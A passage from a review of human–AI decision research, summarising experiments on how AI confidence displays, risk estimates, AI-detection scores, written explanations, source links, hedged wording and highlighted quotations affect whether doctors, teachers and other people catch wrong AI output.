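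Other experiments found no benefit from graded certainty. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, aided by a machine that was right 93% of the time. The machine showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or words, and people performed about equally well with each. With every format, they were well short of the accuracy they could have reached by optimally combining their own judgement with the machine's. Related experiments in Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found that graded judgements from the machine worked no better than yes-or-no ones.

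Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the experiments favouring graded alarms gave people a second task. With less time to check each alert, people may have had to depend more on its colour.

### When people and machines are unsure about the same cases

A low confidence score is a cue for people to rely more on their own judgement, which helps only if they can judge the case well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions. The people also found the AI's low-confidence cases difficult. Even a well-calibrated display can therefore be ineffective when people and the AI tend to make errors on the same cases.

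Something similar may happen in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), found that when wrong AI guidance led examiners to change their decisions for the worse, the examiners tended to be less confident about the case and the AI's output was often unstable. The study suggests testing confidence displays, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends confidence measures, especially for young pathologists, but neither tested their effect.

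*Engaging with AI* (2025) reported a more encouraging experiment, in which people who saw the AI's confidence followed its correct suggestions more and its incorrect ones less. Detailed explanations of the AI's reasoning had no such immediate effect. A confidence display can help in this way if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong and people can find a better answer themselves.

Other recent tests measured how sure people felt, which is weaker evidence of whether they caught errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small test of displays for planning nurses' shifts, found that the display's design affected users' confidence. But more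 confident users did not perform significantly better, and they accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions.

People's confidence in their own answers can also move towards the confidence the AI displays. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that this can help or harm. If a person is 80% sure of their answers but right only 60% of the time, an AI showing 65% confidence may make them more realistic, while one showing 95% may make them more overconfident.

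### When the displayed confidence is wrong

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence if they find out quickly whether the output was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and received immediate feedback. The animation contained equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

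Each participant saw one of four patterns of AI confidence over 50 trials. In the reversed pattern, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| Confidence pattern | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
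| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If c is the displayed confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly the person responds to its confidence. The average starting values were about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. At those values, a person who sees a confidence of 50% thinks the AI has a 65% chance of being right, and one who sees 90% thinks it has an 89% chance. After each answer, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to how far the person's expectation was from the result. An error at 90% confidence therefore changes b and w much more than a correct answer that the person expected.

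Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the group that saw it, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. On average, those who failed had stopped responding to the confidence figure but had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

The experiment was unusually favourable to learning. The machine's confidence separated right from wrong answers so clearly that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time, and participants received feedback after every trial. By contrast, a radiologist may not learn for a year or more that a mammogram contained a cancer, and may never learn about some errors.

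Miscalibration also affects newer AI systems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers from the assistant with their confidence in answers from the user, and found that the models were overconfident in their own answers. A confidence display that only shows a model's rating of its own answer may therefore make wrong output look more reliable than it is.

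Wrong risk figures can mislead inexperienced professionals. A risk figure differs slightly from a confidence figure, but a 7% risk of cancer implies 93% confidence that the patient does not have it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. For each case, some residents saw an estimate that agreed with expert opinion, while others saw one that differed from it by at least 33 percentage points.

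| Residents | Correct management, right estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In cancer cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, even though they had noticed that something might be wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong. The advanced residents' median fell from 5 to 1.

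The study does not isolate the effect of the percentage, because the accompanying statement also told residents what it meant. It had only ten residents at each level and no cases without an AI estimate. The researchers used ChatGPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to write the cases, and residents had no images to examine. Someone who could go back to the raw data might be better at resisting a wrong estimate.

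### Teachers' marks and AI-detection scores

A displayed score can affect judgements it should have little bearing on. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers marked the same Chinese-language student paper on online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented AI-detection program that put the paper's "AI content" at either 7% or 87%. For about half of the teachers at each level, the report also highlighted four sentences in red and suggested reviewing them. These sentences were conventional but had no obvious errors.

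| Average rating | 7%, no highlighting | 7%, red highlighting | 87%, no highlighting | 87%, red highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (0–100) | 73.3 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 51.6 |
| Originality (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 2.12 |
| Language (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.19 | 4.05 | 2.89 |
| Logical structure (1–7) | 4.49 | 4.37 | 3.53 | 2.89 |
| Willingness to intervene (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.72 | 4.89 | 5.66 |

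Willingness to intervene combined three responses: requiring a revision, reminding the student about independent writing, and asking how the student wrote the paper.

Teachers who believed that an AI wrote a paper marked down its logical structure as well as its originality. That belief gives them some reason to lower the originality rating, but the logical structure was the same whoever wrote the paper. Their ratings of the different qualities were so closely related that they may mostly reflect one overall impression.

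The red highlighting lowered the overall score by another 9 points when the detection figure was 87%, but did not significantly change it when the figure was 7%. Du and colleagues suggest that the high figure makes teachers suspicious and the highlighted sentences then seem to confirm their suspicion. This resembles the problem with heat maps. However, the researchers could not separate the effect of the colour from that of the wording.

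The size of the effect is also uncertain. The two detection scores, 7% and 87%, were far apart, the teachers marked only one paper, and only 16 of them had used AI-detection or similar checking tools before. No group marked the paper without a report, so part of the difference in marks may have come from the low score raising them, in addition to the high score lowering them. The study was also an online experiment and did not measure decisions about real students.

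Du and colleagues recommend wording detection reports more neutrally and having teachers mark a paper before they see its report. They tested neither change, but making a judgment before seeing the machine's output has a clearer advantage in marking than in diagnosis. A teacher can judge how well a paper argues its case without a detection score, whereas a doctor who delays seeing accurate AI advice may lose useful information about the patient.

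## Does advice written in words help people catch errors?

Software that has analysed a chest X-ray might report a finding ("possible nodule, left upper lobe"), recommend an action ("order a CT scan"), or produce a paragraph of reasoning that ends in a diagnosis. A finding shows the doctor where to look, much as a mark on the image would. To check a paragraph of reasoning, the doctor has to compare its statements with the X-ray and the patient's history.

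Researchers have tested each kind of advice but have rarely compared them. People tend to follow a recommendation more readily than a statement of risk, and they often find written reasoning persuasive even when it supports a wrong answer.

### Information and recommendations

A recommendation to order a CT scan combines several judgements: whether there is a nodule, how likely it is to be cancer, and whether a scan would do this patient more good than harm. If the recommendation is wrong, its wording doesn't show which judgement failed. Suppose the nodule is real, but the patient had a CT scan at another hospital last week. A doctor who reads "possible nodule" still has to decide what to do and may ask about earlier scans first, a step that a doctor who reads "order a CT scan" could skip.

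*Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for decisions made with AI, makes a similar point about values. A system that recommends actions must assume value judgements, while one that only provides evidence leaves them to the person. The paper adds that evidence is not neutral either. A label such as "possible nodule" depends on how suspicious someone decided a spot must look before the software mentions it.

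Goddard's review favoured information over recommendations, but based this on a single study. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested the idea with 438 clinicians and 516 other people in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers advised them to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

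Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw a recommendation to call the police or to send medical help, and others saw a flag on calls with a risk of violence. The advice came from one of two language models. The researchers had trained one of them to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The table shows how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants did so.

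| Odds ratio | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Other participants | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion made no difference. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, a ratio of 2.82 corresponds to calling them in about 55% of cases, and a ratio of 1.57 to about 40%.

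Participants without AI showed no significant bias. When participants saw the biased model's recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for African-American or Muslim men as for others. There was no significant disparity when the model gave flags instead.

The flags seem to have prevented harm mainly by having little influence. Non-clinicians barely responded to flags from either model, so good advice would have helped them little. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's, as they would if they could tell good advice from bad. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. But the confidence intervals for the two ratios overlap (1.04 to 2.38 and 0.57 to 1.33), and the study measured whether people treated the groups alike, not whether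 each decision was right.

The messages also differed in frequency, not only in wording. A recommendation appeared with every call, while a flag appeared only with some.

### Text and marks on an image

Researchers have seldom compared a written finding with a mark on the same image. The closest test in radiology compares two ways of supporting a written finding. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students assess 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the finding alone, 20 with an added heat map, 20 with an added written explanation and 20 with both. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations, which gave details such as location, size and severity.

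Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. The combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. A heat map may help because the doctor can compare it with the text. If the text describes a shadow in the left lung but the map highlights the right lung, at least one is wrong.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can accurately describe a white patch and still attribute it to the wrong disease, so this rating did not measure whether the AI's finding was right. Kayser and colleagues found that factually correct explanations misled participants into agreeing with wrong findings. Explanations with many mistakes helped participants notice wrong findings but also made them doubt correct ones. A designer who improves the explanations without improving the findings could therefore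 make wrong findings harder to catch.

Every version of the experiment included the written finding, so the experiment does not show that a written finding misleads people more than a box on the image would. The researchers mainly recruited people who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, and specialists might depend less on the text. Short written messages can mislead people even without any reasoning. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, false alerts led most students to withhold a safe drug.

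### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested whether doctors would catch serious errors in a chatbot's advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

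| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The reasoning score covered the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. After statistical adjustment, the wrong advice lowered the score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 points.

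These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted drop in the reasoning score on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Physicians who received wrong advice also did not get the right advice on those cases, so the 14-point difference overstates the harm compared with working alone. All the physicians had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but 20 hours of it was not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

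Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and again inserted errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

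The result is encouraging, partly because the rating did not depend only on a model's assessment of its own answer. But the researchers planted the errors, and language models may detect planted errors more easily than ones they would make themselves. If all the models tend to make the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

### Why fluent answers can seem more reliable

A detailed, well-organised answer from a person is a reasonable sign of knowledge, because someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to give one. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Readers who cannot judge the content may still rely on fluency and detail to decide whether the answer is right.

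Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers attributed to a language model, which were right half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

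| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. When the model was wrong, explanations also raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question, one of the easiest ways to discover an error, fell from 65% to 28%.

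Overall accuracy was close to that of a coin toss because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. People may resist wrong answers better on subjects they know. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of length and content, because the longer answers contained more information.

Doctors may respond similarly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

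Training may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues note that developers often tune language models on people's ratings of their answers, and that people tend to favour long answers. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, so a reader who finds no flaw in the reasoning has not necessarily checked the process that produced the answer.

### Getting people to open the source

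A link lets people check an answer against something other than the model's words. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links were the only addition that reduced acceptance of wrong answers while increasing acceptance of right ones. But participants opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Participants clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, though the difference was not quite significant.

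When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference. Most people who clicked still answered wrongly, although the sources were real and generally accurate. Some may have opened the page without finding the sentence that answered the question.

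In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 participants used ChatGPT and described their thoughts aloud. Their click rate was much higher, at 64%, perhaps because someone was watching. Office workers who use a chatbot alone are probably closer to the 26%.

Evidence on the same screen may be more effective. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online participants assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The AI was right about half of the claims. Participants could use its verdict or choose to "do more research". They all saw how certain the AI was and could click on two boxes to read the documents behind its verdict.

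The researchers varied the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read what made it more or less certain, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
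| Decisions in which participants said they used the evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Decisions in which participants said they used the explanation | 61% | 59% | 34% |

Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts. They made people less likely to open all the evidence, but over-reliance did not measurably increase. The explanations referred to specific parts of the documents, so participants may have known what to look for and needed to read less. Some participants said they spotted errors when an explanation did not match the evidence.

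Only three participants opened no evidence at all, a sharp contrast with the links. A likely reason is that checking took less effort, since participants did not have to leave the page or search a long article. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia questions.

The experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance, because every group had it. Participants used wrong verdicts far less often than those in the trivia experiment accepted wrong answers, but they also had an easier alternative. They could choose "Do more research," which took no extra work and did not require them to say that the AI was wrong. In a newsroom, that choice would mean another hour of work.

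People can also read the evidence and still misjudge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or its use of statistics. A misleading document full of statistics might have convinced them.

### Hedges and visible contradictions

A model's output can express doubt in words instead of a percentage, and the wording strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those beginning "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. Phrases with similar meanings also had quite different effects, with reliance at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the smaller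 differences may be due to chance.

Wording that expresses uncertainty, like numerical confidence, helps people catch errors only if it is more doubtful when the model is wrong. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which hedges reduced over-reliance, while Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier research that some ways of expressing uncertainty help and others do not. Longer explanations of uncertainty can also confuse people. One fact-checking participant was given reasons for the AI's certainty that listed evidence on both sides, and found them contradictory.

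Hedges may also prompt people to open the source. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*), participants checked the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that did not. After checking, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched the content and 16% of those with an unrelated source.

The study had only six participants, so its results justify no more than running a larger study. It also doesn't show whether checking helped participants catch wrong answers. Half of the model's answers were right, but Sohn and colleagues reported how often participants accepted answers by whether the source matched, not by whether the answer was right, and an answer with an unrelated source can still be correct.

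People can also catch an error when an answer contradicts itself. In the experiment with trivia questions, three of the 12 explanations for the model's wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

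The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Even so, most participants accepted an answer that the next few lines disproved. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. This would make them harder to overlook but would not help with a wrong answer that is consistent throughout.

### Quotations that seem to support a wrong answer

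Showing people the relevant passage removes the need to open and search a source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook, in which the relevant sentences were highlighted. The physicians had to rate whether each passage supported the model's answer before they could keep or change their own.

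Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers the cases in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

| Physician's view of the passages | Changed to the model's right answer | Kept own right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
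| None supports the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were very good at resisting wrong answers when no passage seemed to support them, but poor at it when at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. For example, it might state that a drug treats rosacea without mentioning whether the drug is safe for the pregnant patient in the question. A physician who sees the drug's name highlighted may feel they have checked the answer.

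Physicians were still sensible to give weight to the passages. In the cases in the table, the model was right 84% of the time when a passage seemed to support it and 67% of the time when none did. Physicians may even have been too skeptical of the model in the second group. They got 40 of those 75 cases right, whereas accepting the model's answer every time would have given them 50.

The figures on wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the passage as support for it. The experiment had no group that saw the answer without passages, so it cannot show whether the passages made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers.

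Quotations are most useful when the question is what a document contains, as in the clerk example. A physician also has to judge whether a general statement applies to a particular patient, and highlighting the statement does not show whether it does. Chanda and colleagues propose testing systems that warn when they have found only weak evidence, or that distinguish a passage that proves the answer from one that is only about the same subject.
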